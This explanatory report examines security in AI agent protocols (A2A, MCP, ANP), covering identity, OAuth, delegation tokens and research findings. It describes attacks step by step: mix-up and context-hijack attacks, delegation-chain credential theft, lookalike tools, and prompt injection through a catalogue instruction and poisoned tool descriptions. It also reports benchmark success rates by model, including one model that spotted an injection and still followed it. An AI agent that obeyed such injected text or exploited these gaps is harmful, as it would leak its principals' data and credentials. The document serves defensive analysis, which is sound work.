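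1. The buyer's agent writes down its identifier, the supplier's domain, the time, and a random value that it uses only once.
2. It puts these into canonical form, hashes them and signs the hash with its private key.
3. It sends its identifier, the time, the random value and the signature in the header of the request.
4. The supplier's server downloads the document that belongs to the identifier, takes the public key from it and checks the signature.
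5. If the signature is valid, the server can return an access token for later requests, so it doesn't have to repeat the check each time.

The random value lets the supplier's server reject copies of the request, provided the server remembers which values it has seen. Including the supplier's domain stops the supplier from reusing the signature to pose as the buyer's agent elsewhere. The buyer's agent checks the supplier's identity in the usual way, through its domain and TLS certificate.

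The draft is unfinished, with placeholders where the introduction and design goals should be. Its worked example would also fail the draft's own check, because the identifier in the request header includes a port number, 8800, that the identifier in the signed text omits. A server that rebuilt the text from the header would get a different hash and reject the request.

"Decentralised" here means that no single registry issues identities to all agents, but the identifiers still depend on web domains. W3C's community specification for the older `did:web` method uses almost the same translation, turning `did:web:example.com%3A3000:user:alice` into an address on `example.com`. Whoever controls the domain can replace the document and the key in it. If the supplier let its domain expire, a fraudster could register it and take over the supplier's identifiers.

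Anbiaee and colleagues say ANP's identity layer allows "trustless" communication between agents on different platforms. With `did:wba`, though, a service still has to trust the domain name system, the certificate authorities and the organisation that hosts the document, which may not be the agent's owner. Slides hosted by W3C (2026), from the developer who started ANP in 2024, describe a service that gives users' agents identifiers under the domain `awiki.ai`. A user who accepts one depends on the operator of that domain, much as someone with a free email address depends on the email provider.

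Compared with an ordinary domain name, `did:wba` mainly adds convenience. One domain can give each of its agents a separate key, and any service can find that key without registering the agent first. Some other DID methods don't depend on a domain or its host, for example because they derive the identifier from the public key. But a key alone doesn't show that its holder is the supplier in São Paulo, while a domain at least gives the manufacturer a name to check against its contract. Anbiaee and colleagues found no rigorous assessments of ANP's security and no experiments that tested it against attackers.

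### How an agent gets permission to use an MCP server

A service that knows who is calling must still decide what the caller may do. MCP uses OAuth for this. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The program receives an access token and sends it with every request.

Suppose the supplier's agent books deliveries through an MCP server that belongs to a freight company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the following procedure:

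1. The agent's MCP client sends a request without a token. The freight server refuses it and returns the address of a document about itself.
2. That document names the authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the freight server. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the agent therefore never has to guess where to ask for permission, which would give an attacker a chance to misdirect it.
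3. The client reads the authorization server's own description and records its name, called the issuer.
4. The client opens a browser, where an employee of the supplier approves the access. The authorization server returns a one-time code.
5. The client exchanges the code for a token and sends the token with each request to the freight server.

To protect the code, the client generates a secret and sends a hash of it in step 4. It doesn't send the secret itself until step 5, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it. This technique is called PKCE, and the client must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

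The authorization server also has to know which program is requesting access. MCP now recommends that a client use an HTTPS address as its identifier and publish a document there that describes the client. Like `did:wba`, this ties identity to a web domain. It works less well for programs that run on a user's own computer and receive the authorization code at a local address, because one program can impersonate another. Authorization servers should show the user an extra warning in these cases.

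Each token covers certain permissions, called scopes. A token for reading shipments would not let the agent book one, and the freight server would reply with the scopes required for booking. The client can then ask for a new token that combines these with its earlier scopes. This keeps a long task running, but the agent's permissions grow. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived tokens, which limit the damage if one is stolen.

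MCP servers don't have to support authorization. Those on the web should follow this procedure if they do, while those that run on the user's own machine take their credentials from the local environment. We therefore can't tell from the number of MCP servers how many of them check who is calling.

### Which confusions MCP's rules prevent

An agent that uses many servers can mix up the organisations that issue its permissions. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, proposed a rule against one result of this, the mix-up attack. Suppose the supplier's agent also uses a price-comparison tool, and an attacker controls the tool's authorization server. The attack could run as follows:

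1. The agent asks for access to the price tool and sends the employee's browser to the attacker's authorization server.
2. The attacker redirects the browser to the freight company's authorization server, using the agent's identifier.
3. The employee recognises the freight company and approves. Its server sends a code to the agent.
4. The agent assumes that the code came from the price tool and sends it to the attacker's server to exchange it.
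5. The attacker uses the code to get a token from the freight company and can now book deliveries in the supplier's name.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the agent sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. Under the July 2026 revision, the client must record the expected issuer before it opens the browser. If the response names an issuer, the client must compare the two names and stop if they differ. In this example, the client expected the price tool's authorization server, but the response names the freight company's, so the client discards the code before step 4.

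The rule has a gap because authorization servers are encouraged, but not required, to include their name. If a response contains no name and the expected server never promised to send one, the client proceeds. In the example, the attacker runs the expected server and would make no such promise, so the protection depends on the freight company's server sending its name. Lauber chose the weaker wording because not every authorization server sends its name yet, and a later revision is expected to make it compulsory. The older alternative, using a different return address for each authorization server, doesn't work with MCP's recommended identifiers because their documents can't list every server in advance.

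If an authorization server gives the client a password-like secret, the client must also store it under that server's name and never use it with another. The freight company's document might later name a different authorization server, perhaps because an attacker altered it. A client that had stored the secret under "freight company" would then send it to the new server, whose operator could impersonate the client at the old one. The July revision requires the client to register with the new server instead.

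The Model Context Protocol (MCP) limits each token to one recipient to keep services from accepting each other's tokens. The client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and that server must reject any token meant for another. Without this rule, the operator of the price tool could try the agent's token on the freight server. MCP's June 2025 revision already required clients to name the recipient. The rule works best when the authorization server writes the recipient into the token, but not all authorization servers do this.

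Bernstein uses the same technique for its A2A service and rejects tokens that name another recipient, but it still accepts older tokens that name none. This keeps existing customers connected, but those tokens can be used at any service that accepts them. MCP's rules are stricter and require a server to establish in some way that it is the intended recipient.

An MCP server must not pass a client's token on to other services either. If the freight server needs to contact a customs service, it must obtain a separate token. Some servers act as go-betweens and use one fixed identifier for all their clients. The customs service then receives only the go-between's identifier, and may skip the approval page for a user who has approved the go-between before. An attacker could register their own program with the go-between and take advantage of that earlier approval. Security specialists call this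 the confused deputy problem, because a program uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party. To prevent it, the go-between must ask the user to approve each newly registered client.

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the July changes is a new idea. Companies that use OAuth have dealt with these confusions for years. Agents make them more pressing because one agent may connect to many servers across many organisations, including some its developers have never heard of.

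### Recording both the principal and the agent

An ordinary access token may show that its holder can book a delivery but not whom the holder is acting for. This information is easily lost in a delegation chain, where each agent hands part of a task to the next.

Suppose the manufacturer's buying agent asks a logistics company's agent to arrange the unloading of the brackets. The logistics agent has to reserve a slot in the booking system for the manufacturer's loading dock. If the buying agent handed over its own token, the logistics agent would appear in the booking system as the buying agent and have all of its permissions.

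A2A partly solves this by letting the logistics agent pause its task in the state `AUTH_REQUIRED` and ask the buying agent for permission. The buying agent can in turn pause its own task and ask its principal. The specification recommends that the credential then go directly to the agent that needs it. If it travels back through the chain inside A2A messages, every agent on the way can see it unless it is encrypted for the recipient. The specification also recommends binding the credential to the recipient so that nobody else can use it.

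The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a more general method, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, in 2020. An agent sends the authorization server one token that represents the principal and another that represents itself. If its policy allows the delegation, the server returns a new token that names both.

The chain for the loading dock takes two exchanges:

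1. The buying agent presents a token for the manufacturer and one for itself. It receives a token that names the manufacturer as the principal and the buying agent as the actor, for use only with the logistics agent.
2. The logistics agent presents this token and one for itself. It receives a final token for the dock.

The content of the final token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.manufacturer.example",
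  "aud": "https://dock.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "manufacturer",
  "scope": "dock:book",
  "exp": 1791504000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "logistics-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "buying-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorization server that issued the token, `aud` identifies the only service that should accept it, and `sub` identifies the principal. The outer `act` identifies the agent acting now, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that acted before it. The token allows only booking a slot and expires at 00:00 UTC on 9 October 2026. The authorization server signs the token, so the logistics agent cannot remove the buying agent's name or add permissions.

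If the authorization server issued a token without the `act` field, the dock could not distinguish the logistics agent from the manufacturer. This is impersonation in the standard's terms, and it may be acceptable inside one company. When a chain crosses companies, the `act` field lets the dock refuse a particular logistics agent and shows afterwards who made a booking.

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to grant access may consider the principal and the current actor, but not earlier actors, which are recorded for information only. So the dock could not refuse the booking just because it distrusts the buying agent. That decision belongs to the authorization server, which also decides whether the permissions shrink at each step.

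Token exchange works most easily when one company runs both the authorization server and the service, as the manufacturer does here. If the logistics agent took a similar token to the supplier in São Paulo, the supplier would need a reason to believe that `auth.manufacturer.example` issues tokens on the manufacturer's behalf, just as it would need a reason to trust the key that signed an Agent Card. The standards that MCP's authorization rules build on don't include token exchange, so two compliant programs may have no common way to record a delegation chain. The token also doesn't show that the manufacturer wants this delivery at this price, which the signed payment mandates discussed later are meant to show.

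### Proposals at the IETF

Several people have submitted proposals to the IETF that would fill some of these gaps. The ones described here are Internet-Drafts by individuals. Anyone can submit one, it expires after about six months unless its author renews it, and publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses it.

*The did:web Identity Method for the Agent Enrollment Protocol* (Kavian, 2026) proposes a way for a service to check an agent it has never dealt with. The agent signs a statement about itself, and the service looks up the agent's `did:web` identifier to find the matching public key. This method resembles ANP's and also depends on domains. The first version is dated 28 June 2026 and expires on 30 December.

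*A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026) addresses agents that create other agents. It proposes that a certificate authority sign the template from which a company makes its agents, and that each new agent carry a record that traces it to a signed template. A service would have to refuse the agent if any check along this chain failed. The manufacturer could then confirm that a logistics agent comes from a template it has approved, which the `act` field alone doesn't show. The draft keeps this fixed identity separate from the rules on what an agent may do, which a company can change without issuing new certificates.

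A third draft submitted to the IETF would let A2A agents reveal only part of a signed description. The issuer signs hashes of the individual facts, and the agent chooses which facts to disclose. The receiver hashes each disclosed fact and checks that the result is among the signed hashes. The supplier's agent could show that it is an authorised bracket dealer without listing everything else it sells. A buyer would still have to decide whether to believe the issuer.

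## Which impersonations and false claims survive authentication?

Even if the manufacturer's agent reaches the right server, verifies a card against a key it already trusts, and presents a token that only this supplier accepts, the supplier's agent could advertise a skill it lacks. Another customer could also enter the conversation, and an agent further down the delegation chain could ask for the manufacturer's credentials without revealing who it is.

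Lotfi and colleagues searched the text of A2A 1.0 for weaknesses of this kind. They assumed that every party follows all mandatory and recommended rules and turns on all optional safeguards, such as card signing. They also assumed that the attacker has valid credentials and sends only messages that the protocol permits. The attacker may be a client agent, a remote agent or an agent in the middle of a chain. Under these conditions, they confirmed eleven weaknesses.

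### From the specification to eleven weaknesses

Lotfi and colleagues' method, A2ABreak, has three stages. In the first, language models read the specification twice, once for definitions and once for rules about what a party must, should or may do. Merging the results and checking them against the text produced 929 statements. Only 283 of these describe states or moves between them, such as a task going from working to completed. Most of the others specify which fields a message contains.

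The second stage turns the 283 statements into a finite-state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the permitted moves between them. The first version had 38 states and 245 transitions, many of them duplicates. The final one has 37 states and 76 transitions.

In the third stage, language models search the map for paths an attacker could follow. A path counts as a weakness if the rules permit every step, the result violates a security goal stated in the specification, and the specification lacks a mechanism to prevent it.

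| Weakness | How it could affect the bracket order |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody attests skill claims | An agent that cannot clear customs advertises that it can, and receives the trade documents |
| 2. No rule settles which signing keys to trust | A fraudster's card passes the check with the fraudster's own key |
| 3. Conversation contexts have no owner | Another customer enters the manufacturer's conversation with the supplier |
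| 4. Updates continue after access ends | A former customer keeps receiving updates over an open connection |
| 5. Results sent in pieces lack an integrity check | Part of a long quote changes or goes missing |
| 6. Conditions can change between a check and an action | The buyer cancels just after the supplier's agent checks the order |
| 7. Nobody verifies notification addresses | A client has its updates sent to someone else's server |
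| 8. Permissions can grow during a pause | An agent uses approval for a quote to place an order |
| 9. The principal's identity gets lost along a chain | The manufacturer approves a request without knowing which agent made it |
| 10. Delegation can go in a circle | Two agents wait for each other indefinitely |
| 11. Paused tasks have no time limit | An unanswered question holds up the order forever |

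Lotfi and colleagues describe the first, third and ninth weaknesses in detail and list the others only by name, type and section of the specification, so the examples for those are only illustrations. They classify three of the eleven as spoofing: the unattested skills, the missing rule for keys (the fraudster's self-signed card discussed earlier) and the lost identity. The other eight let an attacker read, alter or block something, or gain extra permissions.

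### Skills that nobody has checked

Suppose the manufacturer needs an agent to clear the brackets through Japanese customs. An attacker registers a company, signs a card with the company's real key and lists "customs clearance, Japan" as a skill. The buying agent finds the card, verifies the signature and sends the invoice and contract. The attacker's agent copies them and returns a forged clearance certificate as an artifact. The exchange breaks no A2A rule and raises no error on either side.

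The signature proves who published the card, but the skill listed on it is still only the publisher's description of itself. *Agent In the Middle*, a post from the security company LevelBlue, also covers the abuse of Agent Cards, in its case to "win" all the tasks. A team that runs A2A in production explains on the Agentic AI Foundation's site that self-description is useful because the team's software can read an agent's capabilities from the card while running, so customers can add agents without waiting for new code. This also lets a false description take effect immediately.

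Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign an attestation for a particular skill, tying it to the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity. The client would have to verify the attestation before handing over a sensitive task, using a key from its own list of trusted parties and never one downloaded from an address in the card. A customs brokers' association, for example, could issue such attestations, and A2A could carry them in an extension.

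In Lotfi and colleagues' example, the skill claim only persuades the buyer to send the documents, so the theft would work even if the claim were true. An attestation would make it harder for an incompetent agent to get the job, but a licensed customs broker's agent could still copy the contract. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that attestations don't cover what an agent does while it runs.

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by the AGNTCY project, which develops identity software for agents, describes a badge that wraps the entire Agent Card in a signed credential. If the issuer never tested the customs skill, the badge only adds another signature to the agent's own claim.

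### Conversations without an owner

The supplier's agent can use a context to remember prices, approvals and delivery addresses across tasks. A2A ties each task to the authenticated client that created it, but Lotfi and colleagues found no such rule for contexts. The specification lets a client start a new task in an existing context by sending the context identifier without a task identifier.

Another customer of the supplier could exploit this as follows:

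1. The other customer's agent logs in with its own valid account.
2. It sends the manufacturer's context identifier and asks for a summary of the agreed prices.
3. The supplier's agent checks that the context and task identifiers are consistent. The message names no task, so it passes.
4. The agent creates a new task for this customer and answers it from the manufacturer's conversation history.

The intruder can also write to the history and might add that all future deliveries should go to a warehouse in Osaka. The supplier's agent could then apply this to the manufacturer's next order.

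The proposed fix is for the server to record who created each context and reject messages from anyone else, unless the creator has agreed to share it. This should be fairly simple, since the server already identifies each caller and records who created each task.

To carry out the attack, the other customer needs a valid context identifier. The example in AGNTCY's post has 32 hexadecimal digits, which nobody could guess if they were random. But A2A lets servers accept identifiers that clients choose, and one like `brackets-october` would be much easier to guess. Identifiers may also appear in logs or pass through other agents. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes a product in which each intermediary creates new identifiers for the requests it receives, so agents further along don't learn the original one. This makes leaks less likely, but it doesn't check who owns an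 identifier.

Whether A2A lacks a rule here is disputable. Lotfi and colleagues read the specification's authorization requirements as covering only task operations. AGNTCY reads the same section as requiring a check on every A2A operation, which would include sending a message into a context. The section leaves the boundaries of access to "each agent's authorization model", so one developer could protect contexts under this rule while another could leave them open and still claim to comply.

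### Losing the principal along a delegation chain

An A2A message has no standard field for the principal. Each agent authenticates the agent that called it, but may not know who started the chain. Lotfi and colleagues show how an agent in the middle could exploit this. In the bracket order, the attack could run like this:

1. The manufacturer asks its buying agent to arrange delivery. The buying agent passes the paperwork to a broker's agent, which an attacker controls.
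2. The broker's agent hands the customs declaration to a third agent.
3. The third agent needs access to the manufacturer's customs account, so it pauses its task in the state `AUTH_REQUIRED`.
4. The request for access travels back through the broker's agent to the buying agent and then to an employee. It doesn't say which agent made it or how many agents are involved.
5. The employee sees a request that seems to come from the company's own buying agent and approves it.
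6. If the credential travels back through the chain, the broker's agent can keep a copy and use it again.

The specification's advice to send credentials directly to the agent that needs them doesn't solve this. Lotfi and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce it in a longer chain, because the protocol doesn't identify the agent that made the request. The service that issues the credential can't tell which agent that was either.

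The proposed fix is a signed record of the principal and every agent in the chain, which could use the token exchange described in the previous section. The access request would have to include this record. The credential would then work only at one service and only for an agent that proves it holds a particular key, so the broker could not use its copy.

Developers can already add their own fields to a message. Microsoft (2026), in a developer post, puts information such as a user ID in the metadata. That may be enough for one company's own agents, but a hostile agent relaying the message could change an unsigned ID.

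An IETF Internet-Draft proposes using transaction tokens to carry the original requester's identity through A2A calls. These short-lived signed tokens also describe what the requester authorized. But they are meant for a single trusted domain, such as one company's systems, and this chain crosses several companies.

AGNTCY's software can ask a person to approve a call and shows them the calling agent, the called agent and the tool, but that approval covers only one step in a chain of calls. AGNTCY's post also includes a sample token that lists the principal, two agents, the A2A task and the one permitted action, but AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet.

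### How reliable are the eleven findings?

A2ABreak produced 17 different candidate attacks over five runs, and its automated check accepted 16. Three team members then reviewed those 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected 4 because existing rules already prevented the attack, and found that 1 was a duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 73.3% (11 of 15).

Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of real weaknesses that a method finds:

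F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A2ABreak's precision of 11/15 and F1 of 84.6% imply a recall of 1, meaning that the automated check kept every genuine weakness among the 17 candidates. This recall doesn't show whether A2ABreak found every weakness in A2A, because nobody has a complete list. If the specification contained eleven more weaknesses that never became candidates, counting them would lower recall to 50% and F1 to about 59%.

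The map of A2A may also be incomplete, so an attack that depends on a missing transition could escape notice. When the team tested their method on 14 older protocols with known state machines, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even with a language model matching differently worded labels. It produced 804 transitions in total, and the team says many of the extra ones are real behaviours that the reference diagrams omit.

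For comparison, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it to find attacks. It proposed nine over two runs, and all nine failed the same check. This suggests that the map helps, but two runs are a small sample, and the team built both the method and the check.

They also built formal models of the three weaknesses described above, using software that searches for a sequence of steps that violates a stated rule. The software found a violation in each model, even with A2A's existing protections included, but found none after they added the proposed repair. This is good evidence that the attacks follow from the rules as the team read them, but a formal model can't show whether that reading is correct, which is the point in dispute over contexts.

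Lotfi and colleagues did not try any of the eleven attacks on a running system and leave a testbed to future work. A tester would need only two accounts on the same server to check for the context weakness, using one account to send the other's context identifier. Running this test on many products would show whether developers usually add the ownership check themselves.

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) assessed A2A from published literature and tested implementations of two other protocols, CORAL and ACP. It found that CORAL's design was robust but its implementation had critical flaws, so closing a gap in a specification doesn't guarantee safe software. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with six attacks on systems that use A2A. Some of these attacks exploit the protocol's logic.

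Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity weaknesses to A2A's maintainers. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but they don't say whether it has accepted either fix.

The working draft of A2A now addresses a related problem more explicitly. A passage that AGNTCY quoted in August 2026 forbids agents to treat the `AUTH_REQUIRED` state itself as permission for anything. Agents also can't assume that a credential obtained in that state covers later messages in the same task, unless the developer, the credential's issuer or an extension specifies that it does. These rules should reduce the risk that permissions grow during a pause, but the draft still leaves others to define a permission's scope, duration and withdrawal. AGNTCY doesn't link the new text to the findings of Lotfi and colleagues.

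### Two tools with the same name

An MCP client can also send a request to the wrong party without anyone stealing a credential. Anbiaee and colleagues at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity and Mastercard tested this in February 2026 with a simulated payment. They connected a client to two MCP servers, one belonging to an approved payment provider and the other to an attacker. Both offered a tool called `payments.authorize_transaction`. The attacker's version returned a convincing approval and left a marker showing it had run.

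The client received the same payment request each time and chose between the tools by a fixed rule. The researchers ran 100 trials under each condition and counted how often the attacker's tool ran.

| How the client found the servers | Selection rule | Condition | Wrong provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | First match | Approved provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
| Fixed configuration | First match | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
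| Directory | First match | File names put the approved provider first | 0 of 100 |
| Directory | First match | File names put the attacker first | 100 of 100 |
| Directory | Best match with the request | Approved provider's description has the trust cues | 0 of 100 |
| Directory | Best match with the request | Attacker's description has the trust cues | 100 of 100 |
| Directory | Best match, ties broken at random | Attacker copies the description | 52 of 100 |

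The best-match rule compared each tool's description with the request, which in the paper's scenario asks for the "official bank-approved verified" tool. An attacker can put those words in a description as easily as the approved provider can. If the two descriptions were identical, the client picked at random, and 52 out of 100 is close to the 50 expected from random picks between two tools.

Six of the seven conditions involved no randomness, so running them 100 times added little to running them once. The percentages don't estimate how often MCP users reach the wrong provider, which would depend on how often two connected servers offer tools with the same name and how real clients choose between them. The paper doesn't mention a language model making the choice, and a model might base its choice on other details.

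The experiment does support the narrower claim that MCP doesn't require a client to connect a tool's name with the provider the user had in mind. The attacker must also get a new server onto the client's list or add a tool to a listed server the user already trusts.

Anbiaee and colleagues suggest binding each tool to its provider with certificates or signatures. This would let a client check who supplied a tool, but the client must also be told which supplier its user wants. A simpler rule might have been enough in the experiment. The client had a separate connection to each server, so it could have stored the tools as `approved-provider/payments.authorize_transaction` and `other-server/payments.authorize_transaction`, and allowed payments only through the first.

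The experiment doesn't carry over directly to A2A, but an A2A client has to make a similar choice when two cards advertise "quote for parts". If it picks the card with the better description, it rewards whoever writes the more attractive card.

### Expert ratings of four protocols

Anbiaee and colleagues also rated twelve risks for each of MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. They scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. The table summarises their overall assessments.

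| Stage | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up agents and tools | Higher than A2A and ANP | In the middle | Higher than A2A and ANP | Low to medium |
| Operation | High | Moderate | High | Mixed |
| Updates and maintenance | High | Medium to high | High | Lower than the others, but still a concern |

They favour ANP for its cryptographic identities and credit A2A for using OAuth. They mark MCP down for not requiring tools to be signed, and Agora because an attacker could alter its protocol documents and spread them.

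These ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs. The researchers say they did not use data on real incidents, and they don't report how many people scored the risks or how often the scorers agreed. Small differences in judgement can also change a rating. For example, a risk with medium likelihood and medium impact scores 4 (medium), but raising either factor by one step makes it 6 (high).

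Some of the reasons behind the ratings don't match the current specifications. According to the paper, A2A Agent Cards "are not cryptographically signed", but the Linux Foundation lists signed cards among the features of A2A 1.0, released in March 2026. The paper's first version dates from February, but the current one cites work from April, so the statement was out of date by the time of the revision. Signing is optional, which still justifies some concern about altered cards.

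The paper's MCP versions are harder to interpret. It says that "MCP v1.2" added authentication and that the experiment used "MCP v1.25.0", the latest version at the time. MCP's specification identifies its versions by date. The revision in force in February 2026 was 2025-11-25, and *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives the date in its title as the official version of the next revision. The number 1.25.0 looks like a software development kit's version. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which kit it used and which protocol revision that kit followed.

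MCP does not guarantee identity verification, though the paper also says the authentication added in "v1.2" did. The November 2025 rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025) require authorization servers to use OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of the OAuth standard, but MCP servers can operate without authorization.

A2A's moderate ratings rely heavily on the protection of OAuth tokens, but an A2A agent may accept a simple API key, which often has no expiry date or limits on its use. The rating for MCP's data exchange is based on the assumption that agents share their whole context with tools, but an ordinary MCP tool call sends only the arguments the model fills in, such as an item code and a quantity. A badly designed tool could request much more.

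### Do these gaps belong to the protocol?

Defenders of the current design can reply that a communication protocol shouldn't settle all of this. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a post on the site of the security company Palo Alto Networks, credits a Google coordination team. In it, Fu, Chen and colleagues attribute the main risks to implementation and use, and describe A2A itself as designed for secure interactions. A July 2026 Internet-Draft at the IETF likewise applies existing identity standards to agents instead of defining new protocols.

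It makes sense for a protocol to leave some rules to the companies that use it, because a bank and a bracket supplier need different rules and a single set would suit neither. The web's basic protocol doesn't decide who may read a company's files, and few people consider that a flaw. This argument is strongest where one party alone can supply what the protocol leaves out, and weaker where several companies have to do the same thing or where the party at risk can't see whether anyone has done it.

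When tools share the same name, the client's developer can prevent confusion by storing the provider with each tool and restricting sensitive actions to specific providers. This requires no help from any server. MCP could recommend it, but developers can do it without waiting for a new revision.

A protocol can't verify an agent's claim to a skill, such as knowledge of Japanese customs law. A trade association or a registry could test the agent, and a company could let its own agents deal only with suppliers it has approved. The protocol would provide a common format for attestations, so that a buyer doesn't need different software for every association.

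The supplier can fix the problem in deployment by adding a check of context ownership to its own server. But the manufacturer bears much of the risk and can't see from the outside whether the check exists. If A2A made the check mandatory, its testing kit could test for it, and customers could rely on the result instead of asking each supplier.

No company can preserve a principal's identity along a chain of agents by itself. The buying agent could attach a signed record of its principal, but the broker's agent would have to pass it on and the customs agent would have to understand it. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want the protocol to define the record, though an extension would also work if every agent in the chain supported it. The record would also help with circular delegation, because an agent that found its own name in the chain could refuse the task. Paused tasks are easier to handle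 because each agent can set its own time limit.

Companies can also route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a program that checks each message before passing it on. AGNTCY points out that this works better for MCP than for A2A. With MCP, a gateway can allow calls to `reserve_stock` and block calls to `delete_order`. With A2A, where messages don't name a skill, the gateway would have to interpret a sentence such as "please cancel everything we discussed".

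AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client agent declares the action it wants, though nobody has registered one yet. The declaration could only narrow what the client may do, because otherwise an agent could gain permissions just by claiming them. The remote agent would also have to compare the declaration with the rest of the message, because a client could declare "request a quote" to get past the gateway and then write "order 6,000 brackets" in the text.

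## What new ways to attack agents do the protocols open?

A quote from the supplier in São Paulo could be dangerous even if the supplier is genuine and its Agent Card is correctly signed. Suppose a fraudster has slipped an instruction into the supplier's product catalogue for any agent that reads it to reply with its customer's bank details. The supplier's agent copies the product description into its quote, and the buyer's agent reads the instruction along with the price. Every identity check succeeds because the message did come from the supplier.

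An ordinary ordering program would store that sentence in a description field and do nothing with it, because its developers decided in advance which commands it accepts. A language model instead receives its developer's instructions, its principal's request and the supplier's message as one sequence of text, and works out from the wording what to do next. Labels can show the model where each part came from, but it may still act on the wrong part. Text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction is called a prompt injection.

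### Which attacks come from the protocols?

Prompt injection works on any agent that reads outside text, whether the text arrives through A2A, by email or on a web page. A common standard can spread some other attacks by making it easier to connect. A company that can add a server in minutes will probably connect to more servers run by strangers, and an attacker who publishes one server can offer it to every compatible agent. Other attacks depend on a feature of the protocol, such as MCP's tool descriptions, which are text that the server supplies and the model reads.

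*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of all these kinds on agents that use MCP. It changed only the model and kept the agent's software, tools and tasks the same. Nine models faced 25 attacks, each in five versions with three runs of each version, for 3,375 trials. The paper sorted the attacks by where they enter the system, but several also fit the division by origin.

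| Origin | Attack | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent that reads outside text | Instructions hidden in a file | 53.3% |
| Cheap connection | A server that imitates a trusted one | 94.8% |
| Cheap connection | A tool that imitates a trusted one | 58.5% |
| Protocol feature | A tool description that prompts unnecessary calls to other tools | 51.9% |
| Protocol feature | A tool description that alters the user's values | 43.0% |
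| Protocol feature | A tool that changes its behaviour after gaining trust | 56.3% |
| Protocol feature | A server that changes its list of tools after the start | 76.3% |

Each attack has its own test for success, so these rates don't show which origin is the most dangerous. The averages also cover models with very different results. Instructions hidden in a file never worked on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, but always worked on GPT-5.5, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.3.

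Better models help against some attacks more than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, a related way for websites to offer tools to agents. Attacks that exploited how tools are registered succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on newer models, about as often as on older ones. Attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description were less consistent, and in one condition their success rate fell from 74% on older models to 59% on newer ones. If an attacker can offer an agent a tool in a way the protocol allows, upgrading the model may not be enough to protect the agent.

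Birhan and colleagues also tested an attack that redirects the network connection to an attacker's server. It succeeded every time on every model, because the model's input doesn't show where its messages go.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An MCP client usually gives the model the descriptions of all its connected tools at once. Suppose the supplier's agent uses its own warehouse server and a currency converter from a stranger. The converter's description could include an instruction to read a private file and send it elsewhere. The agent might use the warehouse server's tools to follow that instruction, even if nobody asks it to convert money.

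*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested attacks like this in July 2026. Each agent had access to a legitimate server, with tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server. The researchers put a fake secret in a folder the agent could read. The user then made a harmless request, and the researchers checked whether the agent tried to open the secret or contact a server that stood in for the attacker's.

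The tests covered 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 software set-ups, and 9,215 of them gave usable results. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a call that carried out what the attacker wanted, which happened in 2,113 cases (22.9% of usable results). The stand-in server received a request in 742 cases (8.1%), and in 255 (2.8%) the request contained the secret. These last two figures probably understate the danger, because in another 1,067 cases the agent directed its call to a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but by design sent nothing further.

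The choice of model made the biggest difference.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 cases, though in 4 of them it identified the prompt injection and still followed it.

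Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks and could be more vulnerable to new ones. Success rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 failed in 12.4% of their cases and in 67.5% of Birhan and colleagues' trials, which cover many other attacks, including some that no model could have stopped. Neither figure is an estimate of how often attackers succeed in practice.

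Eleven of the 12 set-ups used a framework, a software toolkit that sits between the protocol and the model. None of these frameworks checked tool descriptions for suspicious content. In nine set-ups, including the one without a framework, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to deliberate protection. The rate was 16.6% for Pydantic AI, which does not load two tools with the same name and so blocked some attacks by accident. It was 4.6% for AG2, which rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. It was highest, at 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code.

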